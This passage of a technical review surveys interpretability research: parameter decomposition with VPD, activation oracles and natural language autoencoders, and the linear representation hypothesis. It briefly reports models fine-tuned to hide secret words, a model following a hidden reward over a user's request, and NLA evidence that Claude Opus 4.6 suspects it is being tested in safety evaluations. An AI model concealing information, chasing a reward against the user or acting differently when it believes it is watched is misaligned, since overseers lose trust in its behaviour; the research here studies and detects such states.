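### Would another decomposition find the same pieces?

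Larger dictionaries lead to feature splitting in SAEs and transcoders, but VPD's random masks should discourage it. If a decomposition replaced one mechanism with many specialised copies and marked only one as important for each input, the masks would partly switch the others back on, and the combined output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. With transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

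They also looked for direct signs of splitting. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% of the live latents had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%. The VPD result is weaker evidence than it appears, because subcomponents from different VPD runs don't resemble each other much.

Runs that differ only in their random seed show how little they have in common. Bushnaq and colleagues paired each unit with its closest counterpart in another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

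| Unit | Average similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, write direction u | 0.48 |
| VPD, read direction v | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrix | 0.28 |
| Transcoder trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoder trained layer by layer | 0.81 |

Untrained subcomponents score about 0.13 for each direction and 0.01 for the whole matrix, so the runs do share something. VPD finds a fairly stable number of subcomponents, but not the same ones each time. This is awkward if the subcomponents are supposed to be the model's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs. Their results don't rule this out, but a researcher who finds an interesting subcomponent should check whether a second run supports the same explanation.

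### Attention spread over several heads

VPD can also split attention layers, which are difficult for SAEs and transcoders. An attention head scores two tokens by projecting a query vector from one onto a key vector from the other. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all the heads in a layer together. Each head's score is then a sum over pairs of subcomponents, and each pair contributes

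(v_q·h)(u_q·u_k)(v_k·h′)

Here h and h′ are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens, and q and k mark the query and key subcomponents. For each head, the middle factor uses only the parts of u_q and u_k that belong to that head. It also depends on the distance between the tokens, so a query-key pair can favour nearby tokens.

In the model's second layer, one head, which most researchers would label the "previous-token head", gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. VPD found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that together favour recent tokens in several heads. Each is important on more than 96% of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

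The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, and different heads attend back over different distances through this pair. A more specialised pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". This pair acts mainly in one head and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence.

The removal experiment is good evidence that several heads depend on the same piece of the weights, but it is less clear that they carry out one shared computation. If six heads read from the same direction on the same tokens, their six pieces add up to a single rank-one matrix. Keeping the pieces separate would multiply the importance penalty by six, so VPD would merge them even if each head used the result differently. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that the heads then copy different information from the recent tokens.

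### Explaining and editing a prediction

To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that kept the right word likely. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to keep "her" likely when they removed everything else. Four of the six carry the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

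These six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's, because the set left out the parts of the model that favour other words. Under worst-case masks, the probability fell below 0.0005. A second search, which included the adversary, kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability held up at 0.443.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much circuit research, since researchers often test a circuit by disabling everything outside it at once. The 200-neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama passed such a test. Worst-case masks are a strict test, though, and a circuit that fails may still get the main steps right. The six subcomponents also predicted "her" in "The lady lost her crown". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with six subcomponents found for "The prince lost his crown", the model predicted "his". This suggests that the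 model predicts "his" by default unless a specific signal overrides it.

They also edited the model by hand. A subcomponent in the third layer's MLP responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score for "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, but fine-tuning was often better. Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned a small addition to the same matrix on 947 examples, and it disturbed the model's other predictions less than the hand edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused less disturbance near the emoticons but not in the rest of the text. They say they cherry-picked the task because the model had several subcomponents that responded almost only to emoticons.

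### Tests by other researchers

Most of the evidence comes from the people who developed these methods. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) independently tested SPD, VPD's predecessor. They first trained a two-layer transformer on random sequences in which a special token appeared twice, the second time at the end. The model had to predict the token that had followed the special token's first appearance. SPD recovered the expected two steps, in which the first attention layer marks the token after the special one and the second layer copies it to the end. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed one subcomponent each. The last value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

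They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". It kept 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two of these were specific to Bryant's name and one to "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's subcomponents in the original model made his sport much less likely to be predicted and had little effect on the other sentence. After the Woods edit, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

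Decomposing a model on only two sentences is risky because the model doesn't need most of its weights to process them. Training can use the spare weights to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the same answers. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that the new pieces had to work with the original layers. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the experiment covered only part of GPT-2 and did not test the pieces against worst-case masks.

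## Language models that read activations

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation from the model under study (the target model) and describes it in words or answers questions about it. This skips a step needed for parameter components and SAE latents, which start out as lists of numbers that somebody has to interpret. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target model with some extra training.

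### Putting an activation into a prompt

A transformer first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, which has the same length as an activation from the residual stream. Researchers can therefore put a placeholder token in the prompt and replace its embedding with the activation. For example, the prompt might be the placeholder followed by "Is this a positive sentiment?" The verbaliser then processes the activation as it would an ordinary word and writes its answer.

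Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, insert activations this way, after multiplying them by a fixed constant. An untrained copy of the target model wrote nonsense, because it had never met a vector from a late layer where a word's embedding should be. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the activation after the second layer instead:

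h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

Here h is the residual-stream vector at the placeholder and v is the activation, which the formula rescales to the length of h. They had also tried replacing h, but this made the activations grow too large during training. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) also got worse results from replacement on Qwen3-8B, but did not run a controlled comparison.

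### Training on questions with known answers

One way to train a verbaliser is to use activations whose content researchers already partly know. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach, called LatentQA, in 2024. A target model receives a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and then has a conversation. The verbaliser receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction.

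Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalisers on a wider mix of tasks and called them activation oracles. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, from seven classification datasets, and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The mix had about a million examples in total.

They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In the game Taboo, a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to play with a different word. The oracle had been trained only on the original model. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best alternative.

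To do this, oracles have to generalise far beyond their training, which covers only facts that researchers can get from the text or the instructions. Nobody has correct answers about everything an activation contains.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no such list. Like an SAE, it turns an activation into a code and rebuilds the activation from that code, but its code is a few short paragraphs of English.

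An NLA consists of two models. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor gets z but not h, and produces a vector ĥ that should be close to h. Both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z inside a fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and constant convert its activation at the last token into ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from about two-thirds of the way through Anthropic's Claude models and scaled them to length 1.

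Training has two stages. The first, the warm start, teaches both models roughly what a description looks like. The researchers cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the text up to that token. The verbaliser learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. These summaries describe the text, so they are only a guess at what the activation contains.

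The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. An SAE can follow the gradient of its error back through its code, but this does not work with text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. In the version for open models, the verbaliser instead writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives the reward

r = −|h − ĥ|²

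If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to predict h more accurately.

This reward doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, training also penalises the KL divergence between the verbaliser's word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

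They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Like the recovery score that Shi and colleagues use for features, FVE is 1 when reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always guessing the average. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### A claim as the unit

The unit in a description is a whole claim, which can express how concepts relate. If latents for "even numbers" and "reward" are both active, it is still unclear whether the model represents even numbers as rewarded or unrewarded, whereas the claim "even numbers are rewarded" specifies the relation. Researchers also don't have to think of a concept beforehand, unless they want to ask an oracle about it.

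Treating these claims as a description of the activation means assuming that words can express its content, that the verbaliser has learned the right mapping from vectors to words, and that the text leaves out nothing important.

There is good evidence that the mapping follows the geometry of the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the resulting vectors to the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for four open models. Between 80% and 87% of the descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. No text had produced these vectors, so the verbalisers' descriptions could not have come from a memorised passage.

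The assumption about omissions is much weaker. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes an independently developed method very similar to the NLA and compares its descriptions with linear probes on the same activations. A probe identified the language of a text 99.5% of the time, whereas GPT-5, given only the description, identified it 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. Adding multilingual text to the training raised this to 78.5%. Chalnev also tested multiplication problems such as "4 * 7 =". When the answer had two digits, none of the 50 descriptions contained it, although a probe identified the first digit every time. A probe is the better tool if a researcher already knows what to look for.

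Longer training doesn't always make the descriptions more complete. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Every test score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book in its input was written. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these facts were replaced by others that helped reconstruction more.

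### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Because the reconstructor turns text into vectors, researchers can edit a description and test the effect on the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, suggesting that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

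They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the reconstructor on both versions and used the difference for steering:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

The researchers added a multiple of Δ only to the activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some successes were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not fully preserve it.

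The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that the model would be rewarded for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token in the system prompt. Steering with the difference increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, even though the edit didn't name any number to produce.

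### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a text that gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described the text as being about somebody's real name, but in a single sentence it gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

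General claims are more reliable than specific ones. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about finer details. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of claims from the four released NLAs for open models. These figures cover only claims that can be compared with the text. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check and may not be more accurate.

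Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce the rate of false claims, but it stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became more informative, for example by better distinguishing "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". Training therefore seems to add both real information and invented detail.

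Repetition can help identify reliable claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims which recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On Taboo words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer.

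Checking whether a claim recurs across descriptions filters out random errors but not systematic ones, because the same verbaliser writes every description. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary used to warm-start a verbaliser, which then reliably ended its descriptions with that sentence. The sentence would have passed a check for repetition. In this case reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, probably because it took the place of words that could have helped the reconstructor.

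Researchers can also reward accuracy directly. For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mostly by becoming vague.

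### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a deeper limitation of an NLA's reward. Suppose a description makes two claims: that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right region of activation space. The second could then be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, it earns credit for moving ĥ closer to h, whether or not it is true.

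Chalnev's results show that reconstructing activations well doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions. He described each of 1,000 activations, reconstructed a vector from each description, and looked for the original activation closest to that vector. It was the right one 95.7% of the time. Yet for a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev says the retrieval score mostly confirms that the cycle from activation to description and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

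Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference more directly in one released NLA by using the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The activation's own description matched better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a fluent copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. This second result is harder to interpret because the "true" descriptions came from the verbaliser and may have had errors too.

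Šekrst and Geld propose checking a claim by running the rhyme experiment on one clause at a time. A researcher edits the clause and runs the reconstructor again. If ĥ doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause. If it does change, the researcher can steer the target model with the difference between the old and new ĥ and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause implies.

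This is a much better test than reconstruction, but as with any steering vector, the edit might work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the reward experiment doesn't show whether the researchers changed a belief about the reward or only a representation of what the prompt said.

Descriptions are hardest to verify for the states that safety researchers most want to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often in safety evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This supports the claim that the model suspects a test, but Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would follow the same pattern. The descriptions do seem to track something that distinguishes tests from real use,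 which is enough for some purposes, but this does not establish that the verbaliser has named it correctly.

An unreliable description can still be useful if there is an independent way to check it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native speaker of that language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, and they found prompts there that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

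### Reading the activation or guessing the text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes another problem, called text inversion. Most of an oracle's training is predicting the tokens near an activation, so it can learn to reconstruct the surrounding text and base its answer on that. The answer may be right, but anyone could have given it by reading the original text.

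The verbaliser can also add its own inferences to a description. If it recovers a maths problem from an activation, it may solve the problem while writing the description, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the target model had already found the answer. Lek and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues showing that descriptions can contain information that comes from the verbaliser instead of the activation.

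To rule out text inversion, researchers can keep the text the same and change the target model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, made three copies of each of four open models and fine-tuned each copy to hide a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave all the copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and used NLAs trained on the original models to describe the activations. The descriptions named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. Still, a word that a model has been fine-tuned to hint at may be easier to read from activations than ordinary knowledge.

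Bazzani and Mossing tested less artificial information: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B nearly always guessed these more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Descriptions that merely reproduced the text shouldn't have helped. However, the verbaliser was trained on summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned from them to draw conclusions that Qwen does not normally state.

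Descriptions have been less helpful for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and others in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This may be because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

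Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage text inversion by changing the training questions. They split the target model's written reasoning in two and had Claude write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on their set of tests, where 0 is chance. Further changes, including using activations from several layers, brought it to 0.435. The researchers describe the gain in capability as marginal, but say the oracles became noticeably less vague and easier to use.

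### Concepts an oracle fails to report

One might expect an oracle to read a fine-tuned model better after training on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with different secret words and trained a separate oracle on each copy. They then compared how often each kind of oracle named the secret word:

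| The oracle trained on | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for copies that learned only to play the game and give helpful hints. For copies that learned to refuse questions about the secret, the secret word was harder for every oracle to name, and the differences were smaller.

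Linear probes could still detect the secret word inside the oracles that failed to report it. The word had therefore reached the oracles, but later layers kept it out of their answers. A plausible explanation is that the oracles learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in all of the training activations but never helped them answer a question.

If a verbaliser doesn't mention a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, as is an inactive SAE latent. Auditors can reduce the risk of missing a concept by using a verbaliser trained on the original model. Torrielli and colleagues used this approach successfully, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs reconstruct activations from lightly fine-tuned copies almost as well as those from the original, except in the largest of their four models. For a very important concept, it would be sensible to train a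 probe as well.

### Wording, warm starts and seeds

An oracle's results depend on how a researcher asks the question and reads the reply. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the topic. In a test for sycophancy, this gave an accuracy of 0.50, which looks like guessing. When they instead compared the oracle's raw scores for "Yes" and "No", its AUROC was 0.83, so the oracle could distinguish the cases even though its answers didn't show it.

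The number of activations the oracle receives also affects its performance. When asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50.

NLAs avoid the problem of wording because nobody asks them a question, but they depend on the warm start. Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary summaries and one with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. They had another Claude model judge the resulting claims against the text:

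| Warm-start summaries | Accurate claims after the warm start | Accurate claims at the end | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The NLA trained on falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the other NLA, even though more than 99% of its claims were wrong. This is the strongest evidence for Šekrst and Geld's argument. However, the false summaries still quoted the end of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words therefore seem to account for most of the reconstruction score.

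The accuracy figures may not apply to larger models, because Zhang and Turner used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, which is another reason not to judge descriptions by their reconstruction score.

It is less clear how much a description depends on the random seed. Bazzani and Mossing trained most of their NLAs with three seeds. On a test of whether descriptions reveal that a model has made up a fact, results varied so much between seeds that they did not use the test to compare designs. Their other comparisons use average scores, which cannot show whether two verbalisers produce the same claims about the same activation. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with different seeds, many latents did not reappear. An auditor who relies on a specific claim should therefore check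 whether an NLA trained with another seed also produces it.

### Changing what training rewards

Some true and useful descriptions do not increase the ordinary NLA reward. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Without a description, a reconstructor that guesses "right" has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for those directions, an average of 2. If the description says "horizontal", only right and left remain, with errors of 0 and 4, and the average is still 2. The description rules out half the possibilities without improving the best guess.

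Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies halfway between right and up, the description "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as right, so it earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims, and its descriptions were better written.

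An ordinary NLA reads one layer and can miss information that is clearer at another, so Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. It became better at naming secret words and injected concepts that were easier to read in early layers.

Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for descriptions that distinguish a true account from a similar false one, a skill he found lacking in his test. This training needs examples that researchers know to be true or false, which they can currently get for claims about the text but not for claims about what the model believes or intends. Flow-NLA doesn't need labeled examples, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it still rewards a description for predicting the activation, so a false claim that helps with the prediction can earn a reward.

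## The evidence for and against linear representation

Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all treat concepts as directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks themselves represent features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) found 5 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. These papers don't all mean the same thing by "linear", and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

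### Four meanings of "linear"

Let z be the strength of a concept, such as how positive a film review is, and let h be the activation. "Linear" can then refer to at least four claims:

| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function can read the concept | w·h + b ≈ z | A nonlinear probe reads the concept well and no linear probe does |
| The concept occupies one direction | Changing z moves h along a fixed vector d | The activation moves in different directions for different values of z |
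| The concept's strength scales along that direction | The concept contributes zd | Distance along d is not proportional to z |
| Concepts combine by addition | h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … | What one concept contributes depends on the others |

Some of these claims can hold for a concept when others don't. Suppose a network places reviews of strength 1, 2 and 3 at distances 1, 10 and 100 along one direction. The concept occupies a single direction, but distance along it isn't proportional to strength. A linear function can put the reviews in the right order but can't recover their strengths. Scaling also has practical limits. Braun cites studies in which strong steering made a model's text worse.

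### The strong and weak hypotheses

Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with separating two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that directions represent *all* the features a network uses, and the weak version is that they represent *some* of them.

A single feature that a network uses but does not represent as a direction is enough to refute the strong version, but not the weak one, which is only that some features are linear. Refuting the weak version would require showing that no feature is linear in any network. It is therefore very likely true, but researchers can't use it to predict whether the next feature they study will be linear.

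Lee and colleagues propose testing one feature at a time. A researcher names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset, and chooses an acceptable error ε. The feature is linear in that setting if some W and b satisfy

average of loss(Wh + b, y) ≤ ε

where y is the feature's correct value for each input. This tests only whether a linear function can read the feature, not whether the model uses it.

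### Word vectors and the theory of the last layer

Early evidence came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found regularities such as

king − queen ≈ man − woman

The same vector changes the gender of two different words, which supports the claims about direction and addition. Researchers test for such regularities with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" A program computes b − a + c from the words' vectors and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on such questions, but its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger test set called BATS. Many relations between words evidently do not correspond to a shared direction, at least in GloVe.

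The results for language models are also mixed. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues found directions in Llama 2 7B for gender, for translation from English to French, and for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. They also reported that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions under a suitable measure of angle. Golechha and Nandi weakened that finding by pointing out that random directions are also nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

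There is a theoretical reason to expect linear structure in a model's last layer. The model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(h·u_y), where h is the final activation and u_y is a vector for that word. Its preference between two words is therefore

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h·(u_king − u_queen)

The right-hand side is a linear function of h, whatever the model has learned. If the differences for king and queen, man and woman, and other such pairs point in the same direction, that direction controls the gender of the next word. Jiang and colleagues showed that this output formula, together with the usual training loss, encourages linear structure.

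This argument applies only to the last layer, because it requires h to be the vector that enters the final formula. Activations in earlier layers still pass through nonlinear blocks. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. For example, Agarwal and colleagues studied refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three other concepts in a 28-layer model, and found that probes and steering worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

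A less formal argument applies to every layer. An MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if a linear function can extract it. Other features would need more steps. This is a reason to expect linear features, but it doesn't prove that training produces them.

### How many features fit

Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, but later layers also have to read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how much space this takes. They suppose that there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The activation is

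h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

where aᵢ is the direction that stores feature i. A linear probe bᵢ then reads

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + interference from the other active features

Each reading has to be within ε of the true strength for every possible combination of active features. If bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and every overlap between a probe and another feature's direction is below ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Random directions achieve this, with high probability, once the number of dimensions is roughly

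k² log m / ε²

The number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from a thousand features to a million doubles it. The number of *active* features, k, matters far more. If k doubles, each overlap has to be half as large, which requires four times as many dimensions when the directions are random.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no arrangement of directions does much better than this. With nonlinear reading, the number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to k log(m/k), so doubling k roughly doubles the number needed. Storing features linearly therefore takes fewer dimensions than storing them so that they can also be read linearly, and adding a constant and an activation function to each linear probe doesn't remove the gap.

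The calculation shows that a linear code can hold a huge number of features, but not that language models use one. It also assumes that readings must be accurate even in the worst case. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of up to 300 SAE latents were active on a token. The square of 300 is 90,000, while residual streams typically have only thousands of coordinates. The theorem doesn't give exact constants, but this suggests that linear readings of real models can't be accurate for every combination of features. The models may work anyway because the worst combinations rarely occur.

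The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the one that reads it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). These directions are only 45 degrees apart, but the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both features exactly. With "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3, the activation is (5, 3), and the probes return 2 and 3. To avoid interference, each probe only has to be perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction. Garg and colleagues think this explains some of the confusion over whether an SAE's encoder or decoder gives a feature's true direction. The encoder reads features and the decoder writes them, so their directions can differ without either being wrong.

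### Black and white, or mine and yours

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on sequences of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces. They then looked for the state of the board in the model's activations and concluded that the model represented it nonlinearly. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time.

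Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell instead whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were about 99% accurate in the middle of the model.

A little algebra shows how both results can be true. Let m be 1 if the piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

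colour = m × t

Suppose the model stores m and t along two perpendicular directions. Black pieces lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white pieces at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the colours. A linear probe for colour fails even though the model represents both m and t linearly.

"Mine" and "yours" are also natural concepts for this model, because describing the pieces this way makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. The strong hypothesis is about the features a network uses, so a failed probe for colour counts against it only if the network uses colour. But researchers could defend the hypothesis forever by redefining each feature that fails, so each new definition has to pass a test of its own, as this one did.

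### Weekdays in a circle

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. If we number the days from 0 to 6, we can write a circle as

h = h₀ + cos(2πk/7) p + sin(2πk/7) q

where k is the number of the day and p and q are perpendicular directions of equal length. The step from Monday to Tuesday is a different vector from the step from Thursday to Friday. If every step were the same, taking seven of them would lead far away from Monday instead of back to it.

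The circle therefore refutes the claim that each concept is represented by one direction, with its strength measured along it. It is still compatible with addition, since p and q can add to the rest of the activation. The days form the corners of a seven-sided figure, and a straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear probe can separate Monday from the other days. But no linear function returns the day's number, because its value would have to rise from 0 to 6 and then drop back to 0 in one step, whereas a linear function rises and falls smoothly around the circle.

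This explains why researchers classify the same finding differently. Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, whereas *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such features as linear but multi-dimensional. The finding contradicts the strong hypothesis only if that hypothesis requires a single direction for every feature, rather than allowing a feature to occupy a plane.

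### Position as size

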